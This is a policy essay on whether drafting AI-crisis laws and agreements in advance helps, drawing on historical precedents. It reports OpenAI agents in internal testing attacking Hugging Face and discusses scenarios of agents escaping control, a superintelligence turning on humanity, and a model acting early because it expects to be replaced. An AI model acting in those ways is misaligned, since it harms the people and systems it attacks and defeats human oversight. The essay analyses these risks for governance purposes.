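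In these responses, people relied far more on existing institutions than on agreements or bills drafted in advance. Police, regulators, a parliamentary committee and safety researchers could all begin work without a new law. Apart from the AI Kill Switch Act, there is little sign that anyone used a text written for such an incident. By early December, none of the measures prompted by the two incidents seems to have become a binding rule.

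### Did advance planning help?

A planning memo known as the "February 2020" checklist makes the most direct claim that preparation worked. The memo, written for an event in early 2026, is named after the month before COVID-19 took over politics in much of the world. It argues that every AI organisation should pick the one to three crises most likely to make AI the leading political issue and write a list of specific tasks for each. It also recommends that staff update the lists twice a year and use them to decide what to do in advance, such as getting to know the officials and legislative aides they would need to call.

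The author published the memo after the Hugging Face attack, with a note saying that some people had found plans inspired by it very useful in responding. This could well be true, because a group that has already decided who will call which official should be able to act faster than one that still has to meet to decide.

But the evidence is one person's summary of what a few unnamed people told them. The summary doesn't describe what the groups did, how much time they saved or whether any official acted differently as a result. People who found their plans useless also had less reason to get in touch. A better test would compare how quickly and accurately groups with and without plans briefed officials after July 21, but nobody seems to have done this.

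### Did a policy window open?

Security and safety staff at the AI companies got stricter monitoring and pauses in training within weeks. Kwon said OpenAI had substantially increased the share of its computing power devoted to alignment (making models do what people intend), to a low double-digit percentage. Executives could order these changes without persuading a legislature, which helps explain why they happened so quickly.

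Australian ministers had a smaller window. In Kingdon's terms, they had a visible problem and a receptive public, but no finished proposal. A survey in August, before the Medicare breach became public, found that 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). In the 47 days between Albanese's announcement and the review's recommendations, the government got only as far as deciding which rules to consider, and it might have got further with a bill written beforehand.

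There was no comparable opening for a binding global agreement. The United States and China agreed in September to set up their incident channel, but Leicht expects small shocks to produce narrow deals of this kind.

The incidents were also too small to test what Wilkinson and colleagues say about crises. Hugging Face lost copies of private code and some passwords. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had read patient records in Australia, and Albanese called the hack minor. Neither event did the large, visible harm that would force governments to act at once, so the lack of a treaty afterwards is no evidence that a real crisis would fail to produce one. The failures to notice and report the incidents are more informative, because both tasks would be harder in a larger incident.

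Britain may provide a stronger test because the public felt the harm directly. In late November, an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions locked people out of the online systems for their benefits and pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI had enabled it, ordered an urgent investigation and a review of government cyber defences, and called for "global guardrails" (ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026)). However, people may have been directing the attack. By the start of December, it was too early to know whether anything binding would follow.

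Australia's planned law will be a test of whether governments need to draft rules before a crisis. If parliament passes strong rules in 2027, the text will have been written almost entirely after the Medicare breach, which would weaken the case for drafting early. That case would look stronger, at least for national laws, if the bill stalls once the breach is out of the news.

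## Whose interests would advance preparation entrench?

If a finished bill had been ready in September, Australian ministers could have taken it to parliament while the Medicare breach was still in the news. But someone would have had to write it earlier, when few people were paying attention, and the people most willing to do that work often have a lot to gain from the result.

A serious objection to advance preparation is that it causes entrenchment, which means that arrangements give a lasting advantage to those who designed them. Drafting an emergency law in calm times is slow and dull. Ministries, big companies and security agencies can pay people to do it for years, while a small state or a patients' group usually can't. When the crisis comes, frightened legislators adopt the text without reading it closely, because it was prepared so that they could act quickly. Afterwards, new agencies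 hire staff, companies build their products around the rules, and both resist changing them.

The case for preparation depends on ready-made texts shaping what governments adopt. If they do, whoever writes them has a great deal of power. Supporters of preparation can't easily play down the influence of these texts without weakening their own reason for writing them.

### Rich countries and their allies

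Institutions dominated by advanced economies wrote many of the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, so developing countries had little say in them. Wilkinson and colleagues think this exclusion helped to entrench inequalities that persist today.

The history complicates both sides' arguments a little. Before the crisis, the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules on bank capital, had members from 13 countries, nearly all of them rich and European. During 2009 it admitted 14 more jurisdictions, including Brazil, China, India and South Africa. The crisis led the committee to admit countries it had left out in calmer years, probably because the rich countries now needed the large emerging economies' cooperation. Most countries still had no seat, and a poor country with small banks had nothing the others urgently needed.

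AI response teams could repeat the pattern. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest building them on groups whose members already share intelligence or trust one another, such as the EU, the G7, the Southeast Asian association ASEAN and the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). That makes sense if the teams must exchange secrets quickly. But if an American-made agent disabled an electricity company in Ghana and a team from the allied institutes flew in, that team would decide which records to copy and where to analyse them. Its governments would then announce whether the developer, a hostile state or the company's own staff were to blame, and Ghana, with few experts of its own, would struggle to dispute their conclusion.

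Wilkinson and colleagues also expect the teams' work to influence later rules on monitoring and sharing information. The countries that staffed the teams would therefore have a head start in writing those rules too.

They do recognise the danger, and recommend crisis training for poorer countries, regional crisis hubs, and shared forensic facilities that any country could use. With these, Ghana could at least check the team's findings, though it still wouldn't have a vote on the rules. The countries they describe as important in crisis negotiations are middle powers such as India, Singapore and Qatar, which can host talks, swing a vote or hold up a supply chain.

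### Companies that bring their own draft

An official who needs a workable rule within days has to ask someone whether it is technically possible, and the people who know mostly work for AI companies. Companies can also pay lobbyists to make their case. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists in the United States. The digital industry reportedly spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50 per cent more than four years earlier.

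In *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), the Canadian journalist Naomi Klein argues that free-market economists and business interests have repeatedly used wars, coups and natural disasters to push through privatisation and spending cuts that voters would normally reject. She quotes the economist Milton Friedman's claim that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". Friedman thought economists should keep such ideas ready, an argument very close to the case for ready-made agreements.

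Klein's best-known example is New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Within nineteen months, she reports, the city's school board went from running 123 schools to running 4, while the number of charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, rose from 7 to 31. Economists at Tulane University later found that the reforms had raised test scores and graduation rates. So the change may have been good for pupils, even though officials made it while many parents were scattered across the country.

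The main criticism of Klein is that she picks cases that fit her theory. The Depression brought the New Deal, and the crash of 2008 brought tighter bank rules, the opposite of what her theory predicts. Klein doesn't object to using crises as such, though. In *This Changes Everything* (2014), she urges her own side to use the climate crisis to win reforms it has wanted for years.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version of a bill on private certification of AI systems, sponsored by an organisation called Fathom that hoped to become a certifier. Fathom thought it was one of only a handful of qualified organisations. Under that version, if a certified system injured someone, its developer would have had a complete defence in court, except against a claim of intentional misconduct. The state's attorney general would have chosen the certifiers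 but could not have changed their plans, and certifiers would have audited their own independence.

After the committee's hearing on April 29, 2025, the May 1 version of the bill gave certified developers only a presumption that they had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version on September 9, 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that audits are voluntary and that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a company's liability.

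Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day. It sets up a register of AI auditors, who may not review their own earlier work or have financial or other interests that would impair their objectivity. An auditor also can't staff an audit with anyone who was responsible for its subject at the company within the previous 12 months.

Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports that Anthropic had endorsed the bills in August and OpenAI did so hours before the signing. But the industry was divided. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, objected to California setting up a separate system while national and international standards were still developing. In its comments on SB 813, BSA also warned that an official designation can make auditors look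 credible to courts and customers, so California should not grant one without rigorous tests. The warning is sound whoever makes it, because a company could use a weak audit to defend itself in court.

The laws' defenders see them as a way to take safety assessments away from companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state can't expect industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* says that assessors must be independent and that working groups will let others contribute to the standards. However, because audits are voluntary, a company that expects a bad result can choose not to order one.

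It's hard to say how much the AI companies shaped the laws. OpenAI's support came too late to affect the text. Anthropic's ideas reached legislators. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes at length from a framework that Anthropic published in June. But that framework is stricter than the law in that it would require evaluations by people with no financial interest in the developer and let them publish their criticisms.

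A strict rule can benefit a big company by burdening its smaller rivals more. An evaluation that costs $5 million takes 0.05 per cent of annual revenue from a developer earning $10 billion and 10 per cent from one earning $50 million. As it stood in June 2026, the bill also reserved for businesses two of the seven seats on a commission that would set standards for audits.

The timing of the changes matters more here than the endorsements. If a disaster had struck in April 2025 and legislators had turned to the bill that was ready, they might well have enacted the legal immunity. It was removed because people had time to object. The Californian case is therefore a reason to prepare in public and well in advance, and to avoid using a draft that few outsiders have examined.

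Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom asked for expert recommendations on placing approved auditors inside frontier AI companies and on a government-verified kill switch. An organisation approved under today's voluntary scheme would be well placed for a much more powerful job later.

### Emergency powers that stay

The USA PATRIOT Act is the usual example of security agencies using a crisis to get what they already wanted. Parts of it predated the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2000, the Clinton administration proposed updating the rules on recording whom a suspect contacts so that they covered the internet. Senator Carl Levin introduced a bill against money laundering in August 2001, and much of it ended up in the Act.

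Other parts of the Patriot Act went well beyond existing proposals or law. Since 1998 the FBI had been able to obtain records from a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car-rental firms, in foreign intelligence cases. Section 215 extended this to "any tangible things" held by anyone. A single figure for how much of the Act was old would mean little, because drafters can reuse an old idea and remove its limits.

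Congress did add some limits. The Justice Department's draft, produced within days of the attacks, would have allowed the government to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. Congress instead required it to begin criminal or deportation proceedings within seven days. Members of the House also insisted on expiry dates, which the administration didn't want.

Something similar happened with the 2008 bank rescue, which gabsherm traces to a three-page Treasury proposal. It would have let the Treasury Secretary spend $700 billion without court review. Within two weeks, Congress had dropped the ban on court review and added an inspector general and an oversight panel. These are only two cases, but in both the executive asked for a power with few limits, and legislators improvised the safeguards.

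The expiry dates in the PATRIOT Act were less effective than they looked. Sixteen sections were due to expire at the end of 2005, but in March 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. It renewed Section 215, one of the other two, nine times in all, including one renewal that came a day late. Congress let the section lapse in March 2020, so a power meant to last about four years lasted more than eighteen.

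From 2006 the government also used Section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, mostly calls by people nobody suspected of anything. In 2014 an official oversight board said it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

The economist Robert Higgs offers a general explanation of such persistence in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He compares government power to a ratchet. It grows quickly in a war or depression and shrinks only partway afterwards, so it starts the next emergency at a higher level. Agencies and the businesses that supply them defend what they have gained, but Higgs thinks the main reason is that the public gets used to the expanded power.

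One of his examples is a 1917 law that let the president control financial dealings with wartime enemies. In March 1933 President Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the United States, though the country was at peace. A government could similarly use a power meant for shutting down data centres in an AI emergency for another purpose, such as acting against a news site during a protest.

Critics answer that government also grows without crises. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the world's largest public sectors. Growth during a crisis can also be largely reversed. US federal spending rose from about 10 per cent of GDP in 1940 to more than 40 per cent in 1944, but was below 12 per cent by 1948. Higgs replies that spending is a poor measure because a government's legal authority matters most. That's reasonable, but legal authority is much harder to measure than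 spending, which makes his theory harder to test.

Wilkinson and colleagues propose limits on emergency powers over AI, but not an expiry date. Higgs's argument suggests adding one, though the history of Section 215 suggests that it won't be enough.

### Would improvising be any fairer?

The best reply to all this is that improvisation favours the strong even more. In an emergency, a few leaders meet at short notice with whatever advisers they can find, and they won't delay the meeting so that a small country's ministry can read the papers. One president and six companies were the parties to the White House accord on superintelligence, which is apparently a new text. In calmer times, legislators can hold hearings, publish drafts and wait for comments, as California did.

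This is a good defense of open preparation, but not of a plan that excludes the same people who would be missing from the emergency meeting.

Closed preparation could even leave some countries worse off. Suppose twelve governments have agreed on a text without Ghana, and copies of the rogue agent are running in a data centre in Accra. The twelve can make accepting their text a condition of sending help. Without a text, they would still need access to the data centre but wouldn't yet have agreed on what to demand in return for help, so Ghana would have a little more room to bargain. The large emerging economies gained seats on the Basel Committee in similar circumstances.

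A country with no bargaining power would have almost no say either way. It might still prefer the closed plan, because a trained team could restore its electricity sooner. But that benefit comes from the emergency response and doesn't justify letting the team's governments write the lasting rules.

Much of the international preparation under way is fairly closed. The incident channel is between the United States and China. The network of AI safety institutes had ten members when it began work in November 2024, and Kenya was the only African member. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI is open to every member state, but it is a discussion forum that cannot adopt binding rules. So the reply works well for preparation like California's, but poorly for most of what the great powers and their allies are doing.

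### Which safeguards help?

No single safeguard protects all the groups that a prepared plan could harm.

| Safeguard | What happened when people tried it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published drafts | SB 813 lost its legal immunity after a public hearing | Lobbyists read drafts too, and some technical details have to stay secret |
| Seats for smaller states | The Basel Committee admitted large emerging economies in 2009, but not poor ones | A delegate without expert staff has little influence |
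| Expiry dates | Section 215 lasted eighteen years instead of four | Renewal becomes routine |
| Court review | A secret court approved the bulk collection of phone records | Judges may hear only the government's side |
| Independent technical advice | California has set rules for auditors, which are still untested | Companies control access, and advisers may want their business |

The safeguards work much better together. When Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, the public didn't know about the bulk collection of phone records. Congress didn't end it until 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed it to the press. An expiry date forces a vote, but legislators also need to know how the government has used the power. A law on AI emergencies could require a public report on every use of emergency powers, published some months before the renewal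 vote.

Court review also depends on whose arguments the court hears. The secret court that approved the collection heard only from government lawyers. In May 2015 an ordinary appeals court, which also heard from the American Civil Liberties Union, ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. If the evidence for an AI shutdown has to stay secret, the court could appoint a security-cleared lawyer to argue against the order.

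Publishing drafts is the easiest of these measures, and governments could start now. They can withhold the details of how a shutdown works and still publish who may order one, on what grounds and for how long. Independent advisers could then criticise the drafts before anyone needs them, provided they disclose who pays them and whether they hope to win work under the new rules, as Fathom did.

Seats for smaller states are the hardest to get, because powerful governments would have to give up some control. A more modest rule might be easier to agree on. Any country that lets in an allied response team would receive a full copy of the evidence from its own systems, money to hire experts of its choice, and the right to publish its own conclusions. Ghana would still have no vote on the rules that followed, but it could dispute the team's account of what happened at its own electricity company.

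## Could prepared plans lock in poor designs?

A government can publish its draft emergency law, listen to every critic and still end up with a bad law that is hard to repeal. Lock-in occurs when a design persists after it has proved unsuitable, because it is hard to change. Unlike entrenchment, which benefits the people who designed the arrangement, lock-in may benefit nobody.

A plan can go wrong because planners expected a different event, because its trigger fires too late, or because leaders decide not to use it.

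### Britain's influenza plan

*Module 1*, the first report of Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19, concludes that the country "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Hallett, 2024). The country's only national pandemic strategy, written in 2011, was for influenza, although it was meant to be adaptable to other diseases. The government largely abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived. In her statement on the report, Hallett added that nobody had ever properly tested the strategy.

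Preparing for influenza was reasonable, and Hallett still calls influenza the biggest predictable risk from any pathogen. Britain's mistake was to prepare for almost nothing else, although two dangerous coronaviruses had appeared since 2002. SARS killed about 10 per cent of the people known to have caught it, and MERS about 34 per cent. But Britain had only nine known cases of the two diseases combined, which probably made them easy to neglect.

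Mengesha and colleagues blame the failure of Britain's preparations on asymptomatic transmission, which planners hadn't anticipated. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hallett lists widespread asymptomatic infection for every influenza pandemic since 1918. It seems more important that Britain had no system for testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could quickly expand, and such a system doesn't depend on guessing the right virus.

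Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland could have written their own strategies, but all three adopted the UK's 2011 strategy, so all four governments had the same weaknesses. A ready-made international agreement could spread a mistake across dozens of countries in the same way.

The United States had a similar problem after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Officials wrote 15 national planning scenarios and used them to decide what emergency services should be able to do. Twelve involved terrorism, and the others were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. That count slightly overstates the bias toward terrorism, because a team trained for a nerve-gas attack is also useful after a factory accident. New scenarios would have been easy to write, but Mengesha and colleagues report that the old ones went on shaping the list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

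### The pandemic fund that paid late

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 showed how slowly international aid could arrive, so in 2016 the World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility. Part of it worked as insurance for the world's poorest countries. Donors paid the premiums, and investors bought bonds on which they would lose money if an outbreak met fixed conditions. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

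- **Size.** There had to be at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in the developing countries the Bank serves.
- **Time.** At least 12 weeks had to have passed since the outbreak began.
- **Confirmation.** More than 20 per cent of the cases had to be confirmed.
- **Spread.** At least two countries had to have 20 or more deaths each.
- **Growth.** Cases in the developing countries had to be growing exponentially, as calculated by an independent company, AIR Worldwide.

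Euromoney's *Poorest countries finally set to get World Bank pandemic bond funds* dates the start of the outbreak to December 31, 2019. Counting from then, the payment took this long:

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 | WHO declares an international emergency | 30 |
| March 24 | The 12-week wait ends | 84 |
| March 31 | Growth condition first met | 91 |
| April 17 | AIR Worldwide reports that all conditions are met | 108 |
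| April 27 | The facility allocates $195.84 million to 64 countries | 118 |
| September 30 | All the money has been transferred | 274 |

If cases double every week, they multiply by 2¹² = 4,096 during the twelve-week wait. The Bank chose the triggers with WHO's help, using data on past outbreaks, so the triggers suited diseases that spread more slowly than COVID-19.

The World Bank points out that when the conditions were met, the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62 per cent of the world total, so in one sense the money was early. But those figures imply about 750,000 cases worldwide, roughly the total on March 31, and there were more than two million by the time AIR Worldwide finished its calculation. Poor countries also had few tests, and they needed masks and other equipment before their hospitals filled up.

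The payment was the most the facility could give for a coronavirus. The policy had two parts, one covering $275 million and the other $150 million. A coronavirus could release 16.67 per cent of the first and all of the second, a total of $195.84 million, or about $3 million per country on average. This was more than the $107.2 million donors had paid in premiums, as Meenan also points out in *The future of pandemic financing*. That was a good return, but the facility's purpose had been to send money quickly.

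The facility also had a cash fund, whose steering body could use its judgement to approve payments without waiting for the insurance conditions to be met. This worked better than the insurance formula during two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The fund paid $61.4 million towards the two outbreaks, and the money arrived within days of each approval. The insurance paid nothing for the larger outbreak, which killed more than 2,000 people, because too few of them died outside Congo.

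The bonds matured on July 15, 2020, and the Bank didn't renew the insurance. The bonds' fixed term kept a poor design from becoming permanent, but it also left the poorest countries without this cover in the middle of the pandemic.

### Why Switzerland set its plan aside

After the financial crisis of 2008, regulators made the biggest banks prepare for their own failure. Under the plan for Credit Suisse, the Swiss regulator, FINMA, could carry out a "bail-in", cancelling the existing shares and converting certain bonds into new shares. Investors would bear the losses, and the bank could open on Monday with fresh capital. In March 2023 clients were rapidly withdrawing their money, and FINMA had the bail-in ready. Instead, on Sunday, March 19, the authorities arranged for its rival UBS to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs.

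Their main reason was fear of contagion. Two American banks had failed the week before, and imposing losses on Credit Suisse's bondholders might have frightened investors in other banks' bonds. Finance Minister Karin Keller-Sutter said afterwards that the plan was legally possible but would probably have set off an international financial crisis.

The plan also didn't quite fit the problem. A bail-in supplies capital, but Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements. It was running out of cash and losing the trust of its clients, who might have kept leaving after a bail-in. There were also doubts about whether exchanging the bonds for shares complied with American securities law. A sale to UBS offered a quicker way to reassure clients.

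A bank in this position needs large emergency loans, whether it is sold or restructured. Switzerland had no law allowing the state to guarantee such loans. The government had proposed one a year earlier, but it had to create the power by emergency decree that week. The bail-in plan was one part of a package that was still incomplete.

The planning probably helped anyway. The Financial Stability Board concluded that October that the plan had given the Swiss authorities a workable alternative to the sale. The Board has an interest in defending such plans because it wrote the international standards behind them, but a second option is usually valuable in a negotiation. Credit Suisse's shareholders would have lost everything in a bail-in, so they had good reason to accept a low price. Swiss, American and British regulators had also spent years working on the plan together, so they already knew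 whom to contact.

The authorities did use one prepared measure, writing off about 16 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses in a crisis. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled the write-off unlawful, partly because the event meant to trigger it had not occurred. FINMA said it would appeal. Governments that shut down an AI model under a trigger written years earlier should expect similar lawsuits.

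Switzerland now has one giant bank instead of two. If UBS fails, no domestic rival is big enough to buy it, so the authorities may have to use the kind of plan they avoided in 2023.

### Where designs stick

None of these three plans lasted long once its crisis began. Britain largely dropped its strategy, the World Bank let its insurance lapse, and Switzerland chose a sale. The greater harm came from not building other things because a plan already existed, such as a contact-tracing system in Britain. Lock-in may therefore do much of its damage before a crisis, when nothing forces anyone to notice that a plan is bad.

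Laws are harder to drop. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, give several examples of legislation that dated quickly. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that legislators passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a final run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Had the bill taken effect, California would have needed a new law to change the figure. The AI Kill Switch Act also uses a $100 million threshold.

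Winter and Bullock would rather let a regulator define which models a law covers, because a regulator can update a definition faster than a legislature can. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. The EU's AI Act gives its regulator much freedom, but the law itself fixes the rule that certain duties attach to models instead of companies. As a result, it's often unclear whether someone who modifies a model has made a new one with its own duties.

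### A ban on deployment alone

Some well-designed rules belong to a larger package. Leicht hopes that leaders at an emergency summit will take one prepared piece and leave the rest. This is risky because, by the theorem of the second best, a measure that would help as part of a complete agreement can do harm by itself.

Suppose a prepared agreement restricts both training powerful AI models and releasing them to users. After a disaster, frightened governments adopt only the restrictions on release. Companies can then go on training stronger models as long as they keep them inside the company.

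Opponents of such a rule argue that it would hide the danger. When millions of people use a model, outside researchers and customers find faults that its developer missed, and everyone learns what AI can do while it is still fairly weak. Under a ban, the public might see nothing for years and then face a much more powerful system. The 2026 incidents support part of this argument. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested internally, so a ban on deployment would not have stopped them.

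Supporters reply that training is expensive, and that investors fund it because they expect the models to sell. If companies can't sell their models, they will have less to spend on the next ones. A ban also immediately reduces the harm that users can do, and governments may find it easier to pass than limits on research.

Both arguments can be right, so the outcome depends on how strongly sales drive training. Suppose a company trains three large models a year. Each has a 4 per cent chance of causing a serious accident if outsiders have studied its predecessor in use, and a 6 per cent chance if they haven't. If deployment is allowed, the company can expect 0.12 accidents a year (3 × 0.04). If a deployment ban leads it to train only two models, it can expect the same number (2 × 0.06). So the ban reduces accidents from training only if it cuts the number of models by more than a third.

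A ban probably wouldn't do that if investors expected it to last six months, but it might if they expected it to last ten years. Military funding could also replace the lost sales. Even a ban that made accidents in training more likely might be worthwhile if the models already in use were causing great harm.

The theorem shows what drafters need to check, though it doesn't settle the question. Drafters could require that any restriction on deployment also make companies report on the models they use internally and let outside experts test them. This would answer much of the objection about hidden danger and be much easier politically than limiting training.

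### Making a bad plan easier to correct

A modular agreement lets governments replace one faulty part without reopening the rest. But each module also has to be safe on its own, so drafters should ask what would happen if governments adopted it and rejected the others. They should tie together any modules that would do harm separately. Tying modules together makes the agreement less flexible, because leaders who want an easy measure would have to accept a harder one with it.

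Expiry and review dates work best when somebody has to act on them. The World Bank's bonds ended by contract, whereas Britain was still relying on its 2011 strategy nine years later. Hallett recommends that Britain substantively reassess its emergency strategy at least every three years. That may be reasonable for floods and diseases, but it is too slow for AI, where DeepSeek made SB 1047's cost limit outdated within months. A technical limit on AI probably needs review several times a year, while the rules on who decides can last much longer.

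Exercises can reveal faults that people miss when they read a plan. An exercise with an epidemic doubling every week would have shown the problem with a 12-week wait. Hallett wants a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a public report within three months of each emergency exercise and an action plan within six. The deadlines matter because Britain held exercises before COVID-19 but failed to learn enough from them. She also recommends "red teams" of outsiders who challenge the assumptions behind a plan.

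These outsiders could question much about how governments choose their scenarios. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's national risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. A new danger from AI can easily be excluded on both grounds, since nobody has good evidence about its timing or probability.

### Planning for many futures

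Planners who can't agree on what is likely can still test a plan against many possibilities. Mengesha recommends a method called Robust Decision Making, which tests strategies against hundreds of plausible futures. It belongs to a field known as decision-making under deep uncertainty, whose methods governments have used in American defence planning and Dutch flood protection. The steps are roughly these:

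1. Planners list the available choices and decide what would count as success.
2. They describe a wide range of futures by varying a few chosen features, without first deciding which future is likeliest.
3. They estimate how well each choice would work in each future.
4. They look for the futures in which a promising choice fails, and for what those futures have in common.
5. They change the choice to reduce these failures and test it again.
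6. They agree on signposts, which are developments that would make them reopen the plan.

Suppose a government can afford one emergency team. It can hire specialists in AI agents that escape human control, or generalists who coordinate other agencies. Its advisers give each team a score out of 10 in three futures (the numbers are invented):

| | AI agent escapes control | AI-assisted biological attack | AI-driven market crash |
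|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Generalists | 6 | 6 | 5 |

A planner who is confident that an escape is coming will choose the specialists. If *p* is the probability of an escape and the other two futures are equally likely, the specialists' average score is 10*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) and the generalists' is 6*p* + 5.5(1 − *p*). The specialists score higher only when *p* is above 50 per cent. Two officials who put the chance of an escape at 20 per cent and 45 per cent should therefore both hire the generalists, despite their disagreement.

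The planners can then look for a better choice. Keeping two specialists on call might raise the generalists' score for an escape from 6 to 8. The specialist team would then be the better choice only if the chance of an escape were above about 67 per cent. The government would also review its choice if it saw a signpost, which might be a second incident in which agents escaped from a company's tests.

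The method still relies on people to invent the scores, and they can test only the futures they have thought of. Their choice of futures can also reintroduce assumptions about likelihood without anyone noticing. If planners count every scenario equally and 12 out of 15 involve terrorism, a measure that is useful only against terrorism will seem to help in 80 per cent of cases. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their ranking of government capabilities. They also say that their approach shows what a government should have ready, but not when it should act.

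### Build now, decide later

Winter and Bullock apply similar reasoning to AI law as a whole. They think there is a real chance that within ten years AI will change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but that nobody can yet know which rules AI will need. Under their proposal, which they call "radical optionality", governments would build capable institutions now, because doing so takes years, and avoid strict regulation until the need for it is clear.

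Governments would require companies to report on their models, protect employees who disclose dangers, test the models and help companies guard them against theft. They would also hire many more experts, and perhaps keep a reserve of industry specialists for emergencies. Winter and Bullock say the burden on companies would be tiny. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, for example, about five companies would each have sent the government one email every few months.

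The proposal is radical mainly in how much governments should spend. Winter and Bullock argue that AI matters so much that a measure can be worthwhile even if there is a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money. But this reasoning would justify almost any measure with a small chance of success, so it doesn't help a government choose between them. Governments also need AI experts, and Winter and Bullock describe how both the United States and the EU struggle to hire them.

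They consider the objection that regulators with new abilities will look for reasons to use them, and answer that elected politicians should supervise the regulators closely. Because of the danger of abuse, they leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. Wilkinson and colleagues, by contrast, want such powers ready in advance, with courts to limit them. Without these powers, even a well-informed government might have no legal way to make a cloud company switch off an attacking agent.

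Leaving policy open has another drawback if ready-made texts shape what governments adopt in a crisis. A government with excellent experts but no draft may end up debating someone else's. Winter and Bullock partly address this problem by allowing for if-then rules, which governments can pass now. Past experience also somewhat supports their approach, because after 2008 strong institutions wrote most of the new banking rules without starting from a finished text.

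### Easy to change, easy to abandon

The drawback of flexibility is that whoever can improve a plan can usually also get out of it. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy, and Mengesha and colleagues note that any slowdown now depends on verifiable measures by its rivals. The change may have been sensible for a company that feared falling behind. But a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company most wants to rewrite it.

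The World Bank's insurance had the opposite fault. Nobody could shorten the 12-week wait when COVID-19 appeared, but investors couldn't avoid paying either. The Swiss authorities may have been right to want a way out of their plan. If Keller-Sutter's fears were justified, a legally required bail-in would have spread the panic it was meant to stop.

One compromise is to make different parts of an agreement flexible to different degrees. In the promise to cut off attacking AI agents within six hours, engineers could update the list of contacts and the technical signs of an attack whenever they liked. Changing the duty itself would need the consent of all the governments, and nobody could change it while a request was pending. A government that refused a request would have to give the others its reasons within a day. (Such duties are easy to ignore, as many governments did when they closed their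 borders in 2020 without reporting it to WHO.)

Limits on AI models could be easier to tighten than to relax. A stricter limit might take effect at once, and a looser one after 90 days. Companies then couldn't press for an exemption the week before they wanted to release a model. But a mistaken limit would also last for at least 90 days, and officials who knew this might hesitate to tighten limits.

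## Could preparing for a crisis weaken prevention, or come too late?

The case for preparing crisis responses assumes that an AI crisis will leave people able to respond, that they will understand what happened, and that they will choose restraint. Critics doubt all three assumptions, and some add that planning for the aftermath of a disaster takes effort away from preventing it.

Much of the argument is about "warning shots", AI incidents that reveal a larger danger while people can still act on it.

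### A crisis that leaves nobody to respond

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence that had turned against people wouldn't move against them clumsily and give them time to shut it down. By the time anyone saw it act, they argue, humanity would essentially have lost. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), applies the book's argument to crises in this way.

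They also don't expect harm to grow in proportion to ability. An AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence wouldn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as early primates didn't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Any disaster that people survive will therefore probably come from a system much weaker than superintelligence, and people may learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say that a smarter model would have noticed.

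Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with the fire that killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in January 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. They fixed the design, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. AI companies can't trace a model's bad behaviour to a faulty part in this way, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

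The comparison is a good argument against making AI safe by trial and error, but a weaker one against preparing emergency laws. A government can ground a fleet of aircraft without knowing why one crashed, and not knowing the cause is a good reason to ground the fleet.

People who expect gradual progress also think survivable crises are fairly likely. Companies release many models, each much better at some tasks than at others. A model might be good enough to break into a data centre but too poor at planning to stay hidden. It might also act too early because it expects its developer to replace it soon.

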